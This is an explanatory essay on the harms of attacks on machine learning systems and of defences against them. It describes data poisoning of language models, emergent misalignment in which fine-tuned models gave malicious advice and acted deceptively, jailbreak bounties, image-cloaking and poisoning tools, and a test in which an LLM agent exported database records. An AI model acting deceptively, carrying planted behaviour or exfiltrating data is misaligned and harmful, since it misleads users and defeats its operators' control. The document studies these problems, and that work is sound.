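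The 5.54-point loss in accuracy still means more total errors than the attack on a single CIFAR-10 cluster. But it adds only about one error for every 18 images, whereas the model misclassified most images in the poisoned cluster. Which attack is worse depends on whether the total number of errors matters more than the harm to the worst-off group. The labels "targeted" and "indiscriminate" don't determine which is worse, because they describe only the attacker's plan.

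### Spillover in language models

A language model can go wrong in many more ways than a classifier, which can only give a wrong label, so researchers have to decide what to look for. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) looked for particular words. They fine-tuned (further trained) 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught a model to mention something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala, whenever it wrote a poem. The "spillover rate" is the share of answers on other tasks that contain the planted word.

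The attack worked on 38.8 per cent of poems on average and on 91.5 per cent in the best case. Average spillover was 0.47 per cent, and the highest rate for any model and set-up was 6.6 per cent. Two of the 12 models averaged more than 1 per cent. Scores on standard tests of ability changed by only 1 point on average, so an operator who relied on those tests would miss the attack. The spillover rate is also a narrow measure, because it comes from a search for exact words, which would miss "Guatemalan" and any harm that doesn't involve the planted word.

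Broader measures reveal more harm. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) poisoned training data by pairing prompts in African American Vernacular English with answers that expressed racist stereotypes. They then questioned the models in that dialect and in standard American English, and scored the answers for toxicity with an automatic classifier. In a small Llama model with 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, the score rose from 0.6 to 23.8 for the dialect and from 0.3 to 11.5 for standard English. The standard English score therefore rose almost fortyfold on this model, although Abbas and colleagues describe standard English as largely unaffected.

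The results were erratic, so no single figure deserves much weight. A larger model scored 16.6 on the dialect after training with 50 poisoned examples but only 2.4 with 200. Low toxicity scores also did not mean the answers were harmless, since GPT-4o found stereotypes in the same models' answers to dialect prompts even where the toxicity score was below 1. The poisoned models also responded to hostile prompts that the clean models had refused, producing racial slurs that were not in the poisoned data.

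*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that models became more likely to repeat medical errors when misinformation replaced 0.001 per cent of their training text. In another experiment from the study, described in Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, poisoned models also gave more harmful answers about medical topics the attack had not targeted.

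Training a model on harmful examples in one subject sometimes damages its behavior in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in unrelated conversations, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts. Models trained on the same kind of code did not do this when the prompts presented it as teaching material. The spread of the damage therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as their content. An attacker who wants only to plant insecure code might also harm people who never ask for code.

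It is unclear how common this effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on bad answers about one subject often remained strongly misaligned on others. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about the cause. The paper also criticises the usual measure of the effect, a single rate from a small set of open-ended questions. Such a rate cannot show whether the model has become rude, dishonest or dangerous, each of which would hurt different people.

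Poisoning one model can also harm people who use another. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) traces planted bias from a poisoned "teacher" model to a "student" model trained on the teacher's answers. In one example, the teacher solved a number puzzle and then advertised a spreadsheet program called Gibble Sheets. The student advertised it too, on a kind of task that had not appeared in its training. Testing only the teacher would miss the harm to the student's users.

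### Severity scores

Security teams cannot run an experiment for every flaw, so they rate each flaw's likely consequences. The best-known method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how it affects a system.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three similar methods to 56 attacks on language models. They took eight attacks from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning. Three language models rated every attack on every factor. The researchers averaged the ratings, then checked the models' reasoning themselves. Scores varied little between attacks. The researchers concluded that many of the factors, particularly those with a fixed list of possible values, are poorly suited to attacks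 on language models. More general factors separated the attacks better.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Averaging three raters' scores pulls them towards the middle, and similar scores are a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, which the study could not independently establish. The raters were also less reliable with some methods than with others when, as a check, they scored nine ordinary software flaws that already had published ratings. Their full CVSS ratings matched the published ones for seven flaws. Their full ratings under Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which includes a public safety factor, matched for only one, although usually just one of the four factors differed. They disagreed with the published rating on the public safety factor for two flaws.

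*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method that also takes into account where a model is used. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the model, its safeguards and a particular kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. Software combines the answers with a database of success rates from published experiments and ranks the possible attacks by risk. The same attack can therefore rank high for a model that anyone can query and low for one with strict access controls.

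The owner also rates, from 0 to 1, how serious a loss of privacy, integrity or availability would be. Harm to third parties affects the result only to the extent that the owner considers it. A bank that bears most of the losses from fraud but little of the harm from blocking honest customers' payments may give fraud a high rating and blocked payments a low one. A consumer group could rate them the other way round while agreeing with the bank on the technical facts.

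CVSS accounts for harm to outsiders more explicitly. In version 4.0, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams published in November 2023, the assessor rates losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems. If an injected instruction makes an email assistant delete entries from a separate calendar service, the assessor counts the damage to the calendar in the rating for subsequent systems.

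CVSS handles human safety separately. A supplier can mark that a flaw might cause serious injury, but the mark does not change the score. An organisation that uses the product can raise the score by setting the integrity or availability rating for subsequent systems to "Safety", a level above "High". This rating is the same for one serious injury as for many deaths. CVSS does not record how many people a flaw affects or whether they belong to one group. DREAD, an older method in the 2024 study, does include a factor for the number of affected users.

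### Bug bounties and the question of who is affected

Many companies run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who report flaws. For AI products, whether a flaw qualifies often depends on whether the attack affects anyone other than the attacker. In its October 2025 rules, Google offered the highest rewards, up to $20,000 before bonuses, for attacks that change a victim's account or data. One of its examples was an indirect prompt injection that makes a smart home system unlock a door. Google excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report objectionable content through the product itself. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants also excluded prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

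The scope of a company's bug bounty depends on how easily the company can fix a flaw as well as on who the flaw might harm. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the general bounty it launched in 2023 because, it said, problems with a model's behaviour are rarely separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. An exclusion therefore does not necessarily mean that the company considers the harm small.

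The test also works badly when the victim is outside the conversation. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon changes nobody else's account, but it could contribute to many deaths. Some companies run separate programmes for such cases. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that repeatedly get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. A jailbreak that helps with ordinary fraud fits neither kind of programme well, since its victim is neither another user of the product nor the public at large.

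### Delayed, scattered and physical harm

Error counts measure how a model behaves during a test, so they can miss a backdoor entirely. A severity score can indicate the possible consequences, but an assessor who does not know the trigger can hardly estimate when they will occur or who will be nearby.

Scattered harm is difficult to see even after it has happened. In the bank example, the attack causes wrong decisions for 49 customers outside the chosen district. The clean model would have made wrong decisions for 980 of the 9,800 customers outside the district anyway, so none of the 1,029 who now receive one can tell whether the attack was responsible. The bank could find out only by running a clean copy of the model on the same payments, and it may not have one.

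Physical harm depends on facts outside the model. The formulas for target and collateral damage give every error the same weight, whether a car misreads a stop sign on an empty road or at a busy crossroads. Researchers could weight each error by the harm it causes, much as Barreno and colleagues did with the attacker's gains. To set the weights for a stop sign, they would need to know how many people cross there, how fast the cars travel and how often a driver brakes in time.

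## Can an attack on a machine learning system be justified?

A photographer who documents a protest may want people to see the pictures without helping the police identify everyone in them. Small alterations to the pictures can stop face recognition software from detecting the faces. A photographer who makes these alterations is an attacker, in the neutral sense of the word. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) uses such cases to argue that attacks on machine learning systems, and defences against them, have political effects.

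One argument that an attack can be justified starts with who runs the system. It uses the term "legibility" from James C. Scott, who applied it to the way states replaced complicated local customs, such as naming practices, with standard records that officials could monitor centrally. Machine learning makes more of life legible on a large scale, including faces in a crowd. Police forces, employers and landlords usually decide to install face recognition, and the people it watches may have no vote on it and no way to opt out. Clearview AI, which built a face search service from photographs on the web, required people to send it a picture of their government identification to opt out. When an attack is the only way left to refuse, an operator who hardens the system against attack removes that option too.

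Albert and colleagues describe useful versions of three attacks. Perturbation, the small alteration that makes an input adversarial, can hide protesters from face recognition. Membership inference can tell someone whether their photograph was in a company's training data, which may help them decide whether they can sue. Model inversion uses a model's answers to infer private features of the data. Their example is a lender's secret credit model, which outsiders might attack to find out whether it relies on race or gender. A lender that blocks suspicious queries prevents this check, whether outsiders attempt it through inversion or by copying the model, which would be extraction.

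A face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other. This is a good reason to ask what a system is for before hardening it, but a weaker reason to favour attacks in general, because defences can also protect powerless people. Hardening a hospital's model against membership inference may hinder a researcher who is checking where the data came from, but it also keeps patients' diagnoses private.

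Albert and colleagues also warn of an arms race. In their scenario, protesters wear masks, and the state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state hardens it with a published toolkit. When they turn to 3D-printed glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, though they cite published research for most of the steps. The scenario counts against the protesters' attacks, because the state responds to each one with a more invasive measure that applies to people who never protested.

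The proposed remedies come from campaigns against commercial spyware. Vendors would refuse to harden systems for governments that use them against protesters, and would build in logs of use and attacks. Those who propose these remedies concede that voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping spyware abuses. The logs could also help an authoritarian operator find the people who attempted attacks.

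### What do researchers assume about attackers?

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) asked in *Adversarial for Good?* why so few researchers in the field build tools for resistance. They looked for an answer in papers from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, which required a "broader impact" statement on the ethics of the work and its likely effects on society, good and bad.

The team searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust", "attack" and "poison". This left 154 papers, of which 91 concerned attacks on a model's functioning or defences against them, and 88 of those had an impact statement. All four team members coded the 16 papers that the conference had singled out for distinction, and two randomly assigned members coded each of the others. They settled disagreements by discussion.

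| Assumption in the statement | Present | Absent | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Albert and colleagues conclude that most adversarial machine learning researchers at the conference hold both assumptions. The counts support this fairly well for robustness, which 70 per cent of the statements treated as desirable whatever the system was for. Only 43 per cent of the statements expressed the assumption about attackers, which is a majority only after excluding the 42 statements with no clear position.

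Impact statements are also weak evidence of what their authors believe. The conference required them, and 58 of the 88 mainly restated the paper's conclusions. Someone who writes "malicious attacker" may only be using the field's stock phrase. The coders had their own view on the question, and they do not report how often they agreed before discussion. They also left out work on the privacy of training data, including membership inference. Researchers in that area may be more likely than most to sympathise with people whose data a company holds.

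The statements are better evidence of what authors thought they should mention publicly. About half mentioned a negative effect, most often a security risk such as criminals using a published attack. Thirteen mentioned other harms to society, and five discussed the ethics of doing the research.

### Hiding faces with Fawkes

Some researchers have nevertheless built attacks for the public to use. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a program that makes small changes, called cloaks, to people's photographs before they post them. A company that collects the photographs and trains a face recognition model on them will learn the wrong features for that person. When the model later receives an ordinary picture, perhaps from a security camera, it gives the wrong name. Fawkes is therefore a poisoning tool. To make a cloak, the program solves this problem:

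$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\ \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

The user's photograph is *x*, and *x*ₜ (with a capital *T* in the formula) is one of someone whose face the software represents very differently. The feature extractor, Φ, is the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing the face, and Dist measures the distance between two such lists. The program searches for a cloak, *δ*, that brings the user's features as close as possible to the other person's. The limit *ρ* keeps the change too small for people to notice.

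When Fawkes and the company used the same feature extractor, the model never recognised the protected person. Shan and colleagues also trained commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on 50 cloaked photographs of one team member, then tested them on 32 ordinary ones. The plain cloak worked every time against Microsoft but never against Face++. A stronger version worked against all three services on every photograph, but a test on one person's face cannot show how well it works for other people.

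Cloaking is much less effective if unaltered photographs also reach the company, as they usually will when friends, employers and newspapers post pictures. In one test, protection fell below 39 per cent once more than 15 per cent of the photographs were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues suggested that users open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures altered to share the features of their real face. This kept protection above 87 per cent as long as fewer than 31 per cent of the photographs were uncloaked. But if the pictures in the second account show a real friend, the model may label the user's face with the friend's name.

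Even without a second account, a misidentified user generally gets somebody else's name. Shan and colleagues explain that the model will pick the known person whose features are closest to the user's real ones. The user does not choose this lookalike and usually cannot find out who it is. If the police are searching for the user, the lookalike may become a suspect. The team measured the model's accuracy for other people, but only on those people's own photographs, so the result would not reflect the harm to a lookalike whose name appears on a photograph of someone else.

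### Can a cloak outlast the next model?

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that cloaks cannot give lasting protection because the user has to act first. Once a company has copied a photograph, the user can no longer change its cloak, but the company can train a better model on the photograph years later, and that model has to resist only the existing cloak. To give lasting protection, the cloak must fool every future model. Faces change too slowly to help the user, since a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

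The team tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. Against an ordinary model, the tools raised the error rate for a protected person from about 8 per cent to between 55 and 77 per cent. The team then cloaked other people's photographs with the tools and trained the model to treat each cloaked picture like its original. After that, the model recognised protected people as well as anyone else. A company could also wait for a newer model. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a model published in March 2021 whose developers had not trained it to resist cloaks.

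Updating the cloak did not restore protection. When half of a person's photographs had the original Fawkes cloak and half had a stronger one, the model erred in only 6 per cent of cases. A company could also use only photographs posted before the first cloaking tools appeared, because many people already had some online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that they used tidy datasets with one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. Their argument about who moves first does not depend on those details.

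Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argue that a failed cloak can be worse than none. Someone who would have kept their photographs private might post them because they trust the tool. Another model detected cloaked pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall, so the police could single out people for trying to hide. They conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition rather than better cloaks.

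Shan and colleagues had conceded from the start that Fawkes was not "future-proof" and called it a necessary first step. Temporary protection may be enough for someone hiding from a stalker who has one particular program, but it is of little use against a company that stores photographs indefinitely. Protesters who wear patterned glasses are in a better position because they can adapt to a model the operator has already chosen. But the glasses may be conspicuous, and a later update to the model can defeat them.

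### Protecting an artist's style with Glaze

Several of the researchers behind Fawkes adapted its method for artists. Anyone can fine-tune an image model on about 20 works by one artist in less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card and generate new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shifts the features of each artwork towards a different style with almost no visible change, so that a model fine-tuned on the altered works learns the wrong style.

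The team surveyed more than 1,100 artists. Of those who posted their work online, 53 per cent expected to remove some of it or post less, or had already done so. Many objected less to AI art itself than to companies taking their work without permission or payment. After seeing Glaze's results, 93 per cent rated its protection successful. The figure was 87.2 per cent when an artist could alter only a quarter of their online works.

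Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that anyone copying an artist could easily get past Glaze and two similar tools. Fine-tuning with a different standard script reduced the protection even before the team tried to defeat it. Their simplest effective method, "noisy upscaling", adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through a model built to sharpen noisy images, which removes most of the alteration the tool had made.

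The Glaze survey reached artists through professional networks, partly with the help of campaigners against AI art, who may have wanted the tool to work. Hönig and colleagues instead paid online workers to compare pictures, because most artists they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' failures. Artists are better at spotting a poor imitation, but they can still lose work to a copy that satisfies ordinary customers.

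After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their findings, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which resisted the specific methods in the study. *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results from a removal method trained on that version. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues used the protection tools themselves to produce many altered pictures, then trained a network to recognise the alterations. The network suppresses a picture's content, reconstructs only the alteration, and subtracts it from the picture (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025).

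*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed failed to remove the alterations made by Mist, one of the tools that Hönig's team had defeated. But the same study found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did better than either LightShed or noisy upscaling. Participants saw less noise in GPT-4o's pictures in every comparison. Artists may therefore need protection from ordinary commercial software as well as from specialists.

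This kind of research is a good test of the argument about politics, because a published method for removing alterations helps companies override artists' refusals. Foerster and colleagues say they want to warn artists and encourage better tools, and they offer their code on the LightShed website only on request, for research. Hönig's team could add that its methods combined standard techniques that had existed since the protection tools first appeared. Without publication, anyone determined to copy an artist could still have found these methods, but artists would have gone on trusting the tools. By the University of Cambridge's count, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade, a related tool, almost nine million times.

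### Poisoning an image model with Nightshade

Glaze interferes only with people who fine-tune a model on a particular artist's work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes damaging the underlying model to discourage companies from ignoring artists' requests not to collect their work. Companies can choose whether to honor these requests, and artists cannot reliably check whether they have.

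Nightshade exploits the small number of training pictures that relate to any one concept. Even "dog" appears in only about 0.1 per cent of the captions in a collection of 600 million pictures. To attack "dog", the program takes a real photograph of a dog with a fitting caption and alters it slightly, until its features resemble those of a cat. A person checking the data still sees a correctly labelled dog, but the model learns to associate the word with cats.

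Shan and colleagues trained one image model from scratch and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to attack a concept, and the attack succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed on the targeted concept in 84 per cent of cases after further training on 200,000 clean pictures.

A hundred poisoned pictures would probably be too few to attack a large model trained from scratch. When the team trained a model from scratch on a million pictures, the attack needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones related to the concept. If that ratio held for the collection of 600 million, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 pictures, which a group of artists could supply but one artist hardly could.

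The damage also spreads to related concepts. The table shows how often a poisoned version of Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image model, produced an image of the wrong thing. Distance measures how differently the model represents two words. For example, "puppy" is close to "dog".

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
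| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also produced the wrong picture in up to 8 per cent of cases, so the last row shows no clear damage. The attack therefore affected about 70 concepts besides its target, out of roughly 2,000. Distance does not account for all of the spillover. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, even when the prompt did not mention fantasy.

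Shan and colleagues count this spillover as an advantage, because without it a company could avoid the damage by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in users' prompts. But it also causes collateral damage to users who want a picture of a puppy. The attack resists rewording only because it spoils related requests, so an artist cannot get that resistance without harming these users.

After the team poisoned 250 concepts in one model, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. Its picture quality score, where lower is better, worsened from 15.0 to 39.6, while random noise scored 49.4. But the attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures, 100 for each concept, which made up a fifth of all the data in that update. Companies are more likely to notice an attack of that size than one on a single concept.

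Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would help artists even if companies learned to detect it, because a company that threw out the poisoned pictures would be doing what the artists had asked. LightShed weakens this argument. It detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones, and it can also remove the poison, so a company can train on the cleaned pictures instead of throwing them out.

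### The people who did not take the pictures

A company that trains on poisoned pictures bears part of the harm, but Shan and colleagues state that Nightshade changes the model for all of its users. Many of them have never copied an artist and had no say in how the company gathered its data. A defender of Nightshade can reply that the artist altered only their own picture and that the company chose to take it. This shifts some responsibility to the company, but the harm is still not accidental, because the artist posted the picture so that a model would learn from it and fail.

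A better defence of poisoning an image model is that the harm is usually small and easy to see. Somebody who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat knows at once that something is wrong and can try another model. But a person who asks a language model about a medicine may have no way to spot a false answer, so poisoning a language model with misinformation needs a much stronger justification.

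An attack on the word "dog" affects anyone who wants a picture of a dog, but artists can also choose a narrower target, such as their own names. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts how the artist Karla Ortiz asked the Chicago researchers for a tool that would make a model produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. Such an attack would mainly affect people trying to imitate her, though it would probably spill over somewhat to similar artists.

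People with worse aims can use the same tools. The Fawkes researchers acknowledged that criminals might use it to hide from agencies that rely on services such as Clearview AI, though they expected it to have less effect on agencies with lawful access to their own collections of photographs. A company could use Nightshade's method to sabotage a competitor's model. These risks don't make an artist's own use wrong, but they count against releasing the tools to everyone. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing it, which gave the companies time to prepare for its use by both saboteurs and artists.

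### Acting together

Some proposals go beyond hiding faces or protecting art. Kulynych and colleagues proposed "protective optimization technologies", and Vincent and colleagues described the public's "data leverage" over technology companies. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert and colleagues group these with methods for correcting unfair outcomes, or influencing harmful systems from outside, when people have no other leverage. For example, if a navigation app fills a quiet street with traffic, the residents could report false delays there until the app sends drivers elsewhere. The residents would be attackers, and the people on the next street would be bystanders who now get the traffic. When a system distributes a burden, it is hard for people to protect themselves this way without moving the burden to somebody else.

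Collective action can overcome some weaknesses of acting alone. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite *FoggySight* (2020), a scheme for protecting faces from search services, as an example of collaborative poisoning, in which people alter their photographs to protect each other. They think it comes too late for anyone whose unaltered photographs are already online. Acting together also makes harm harder to control. If 250 artists each poison a different concept, each might reasonably expect to affect only a few dozen other concepts, but together they could ruin the model.

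Two such protests reported in 2026 moved far from protecting the people who take part. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes one of them, a project launched that January. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to an almost endless supply of code with logic errors. The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the project wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed source told The Register, another news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. According to Landymore, nobody yet knew how many owners would join or whether companies could filter out the bad code.

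According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit forum devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is poor evidence that they can damage a model in training, because a search summary often draws on pages the system has just retrieved, and a false post can make the summary wrong without changing the model. The false summary misled users who were looking for information.

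Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, makes a similar point about a cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. As late as February, Google's AI summaries described him as a cat who wore a top hat, spoke Cantonese and liked sweets. Wilkowski accepts that such tricks expose the limits of AI systems, but doubts that they count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content.

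Others have asked whether data poisoning is a form of civil disobedience. On the philosopher John Rawls's influential account, civil disobedience is a public act that appeals to the community's sense of justice. Poisoners can announce a campaign, as Poison Fountain did, but they have to hide the poison itself or companies will remove it. As a result, the users it harms may never learn that anyone was protesting, or why. Secrecy does not make an attack wrong, though, and people hiding from an authoritarian state have good reason for it.

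### When does a justification hold?

A good motive is not enough to justify an attack, because the attack may affect people who do not share that motive. The attack must also have a legitimate target and a real effect, and any harm to others must be limited and foreseeable. An attack that meets these moral conditions may still be illegal.

A target is legitimate if its operator is doing something that the attacker, or the people the attacker protects, have good reason to refuse. A stalker's face search easily qualifies. People disagree about companies that train on published art without permission, but artists can strengthen their case by posting poisoned pictures only on sites that disallow crawlers. A company that complies won't collect the pictures unless someone reposts them elsewhere. Poison Fountain's stated target is machine intelligence in general, so its supporters need to show that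 any model whose developers collect its poisoned code is a threat, including one built for medical research.

An attack can have a real effect without working completely. Glaze could be worthwhile if it made copying an artist more expensive than paying for the work, and Shan and colleagues hoped that Nightshade would push companies towards buying licences. The effect should be compared with what would have happened if the attacker had not used the tool. An artist who would have posted the pictures anyway loses little by trying Glaze, but a person who posts private photographs only because they trust Fawkes may end up easier to find.

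Glaze comes closest to meeting the condition on harm, since it damages only models fine-tuned on the protected artist's work. Fawkes rarely causes harm, but the harm could be serious, and the user cannot predict who the lookalike will be. A Nightshade user can estimate the spillover from one poisoned concept but not the combined effect of everyone else's attacks. Poison Fountain asks website owners to spread faulty code without knowing which models will learn from it or what people will build with those models. The damage may also extend beyond programming, since training on insecure code has sometimes caused emergent misalignment.

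An attack is far easier to justify when someone uses membership inference to check whether a company trained a model on their own photograph. The company holds the data, a positive result gives the person some evidence for a complaint, and the test doesn't affect the model's other users. Running the same test on a neighbour's medical record is harder to justify.

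## When does a defence harm third parties?

Defences against attacks on machine learning systems differ in how far they reach. Hardening changes only the operator's own model. Refusals and account bans cut off people who use the model. Deception gives false material to visitors, who may pass it on. Active disruption aims to stop or damage the attacker's own equipment. Defences that reach further can usually hurt more kinds of bystander, but hardening also harms people, including some besides the protesters whom Albert and colleagues had in mind.

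### Hardening a model

In adversarial training, one of the most reliable ways to harden a model, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the formula for an untargeted attack. The outer part adjusts the model, *f*, to lower the resulting worst-case loss, averaged (𝔼) over the training examples.

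The model becomes harder to fool but makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the extra mistakes are spread unevenly across categories. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without this method. The table gives the error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest categories.

| Category | Ordinary pictures, standard training | Ordinary pictures, adversarial training | Attacked pictures, adversarial training |
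|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

With standard training, the model got every attacked picture wrong. Hardening cut the error on attacked cars by 65.7 percentage points but raised the error on ordinary cars by 4.3 points. For cats, it cut the error on attacked pictures by only 17.3 points and raised the error on ordinary ones by 23.5. Jagielski and colleagues would have called that 23.5-point rise target damage if a poisoner had caused it.

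CIFAR-10 has as many cats as cars, so a shortage of cat pictures cannot explain the gap. Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple case with two categories, one more spread out than the other and therefore harder to classify. Adversarial training treats every example as if an attacker could push it towards the other category, which in effect moves the categories closer together. Xu and colleagues proved that the best straight boundary then shifts towards the harder category, so the model makes fewer errors on the easier category and more on the harder one. The proof does not cover neural networks, but they found similar gaps with another network, another dataset and other hardening methods.

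Researchers have since tried many ways to narrow the gaps between categories. Some give difficult categories more weight in training, and others adjust the strength of the training attacks for each category or train for the worst-off one (*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, 2025, surveys them). An early attempt, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *FERD* (2025) still calls large gaps an inevitable result of making models more robust, and *GF-Score* (2026) cites gaps of more than 30 percentage points in accuracy under attack. With the method in *GF-Score*, an operator could at least measure the gaps in a finished model before deploying it, without retraining or attacking it.

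These experiments compare kinds of object, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a hardened face identification system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others, but they did not test this. Their other example is a car that recognises most traffic signs well but a few badly, which would endanger people who cross the road at those signs.

### Refusals and bans

The operator of a language model can refuse a request or close the account that sent it, but often has to guess the sender's purpose from a few lines of text. A question about which medicines are dangerous together might come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone planning a poisoning.

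Honest users usually far outnumber attackers, so even a small error rate affects many honest users. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter wrongly stops 1 per cent of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it will stop at most 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 honest ones. An honest user loses one answer when a request is refused, but can lose their work and their access to everything else that depends on the account if they are banned.

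Operators can look for stronger evidence before they ban anyone. One method is a canary credential, a fake key left where an intruder would look. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who tries it is probably an intruder. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this on a small language model agent instructed to steal records from a mock database. When a debug page leaked the real key, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions. It never succeeded when Ghifiardi closed the page or replaced the real key with a canary, and the system cut it off in 19 of the 20 canary sessions. The canary identified the intruder but prevented no more thefts than closing the page did.

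In another trial, the trap caught a legitimate agent. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debug page, tried the key it found there and lost its access. In a trial with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Two trials are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but they cast doubt on the assumption that only intruders touch decoys, at least when honest customers also send agents.

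Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible bans, which lasted 15 minutes in the experiments. Whether a ban harms third parties can also depend on how the operator identifies the offender. In a test where each client had its own identity, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the system banned the intruder. But homes, offices and universities often put many people behind one network address, and a ban on that address blocks all of them.

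### Mazes for web crawlers

Website owners can list the pages that crawlers should not visit in a robots.txt file, but crawlers can ignore it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, released a tool called AI Labyrinth in March 2025 to trap those that do. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a crawler alerts its owner, who then tries another approach. The tool instead adds hidden links to the pages it serves to suspected AI crawlers. The links lead into a maze of pages that a language model generated in advance, where the crawler wastes time and computing power.

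Cloudflare took several precautions to protect others. The maze's pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, so they should not spread misinformation. The pages have tags that tell search engines not to index them, and Cloudflare never sends the links to crawlers it has verified. According to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation from August 2026, the links also have "nofollow" tags, so crawlers that obey such tags should stay out of the maze.

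Cloudflare may still suspect the wrong visitor. A small archive or a university project may run a crawler that Cloudflare has not verified. Cloudflare also assumes that no human would go four links deep into the maze, and adds visitors who do to a list of known bad actors. This information improves bot detection for all Cloudflare customers, so a visitor mistaken for a bot on one site could be treated as one on others.

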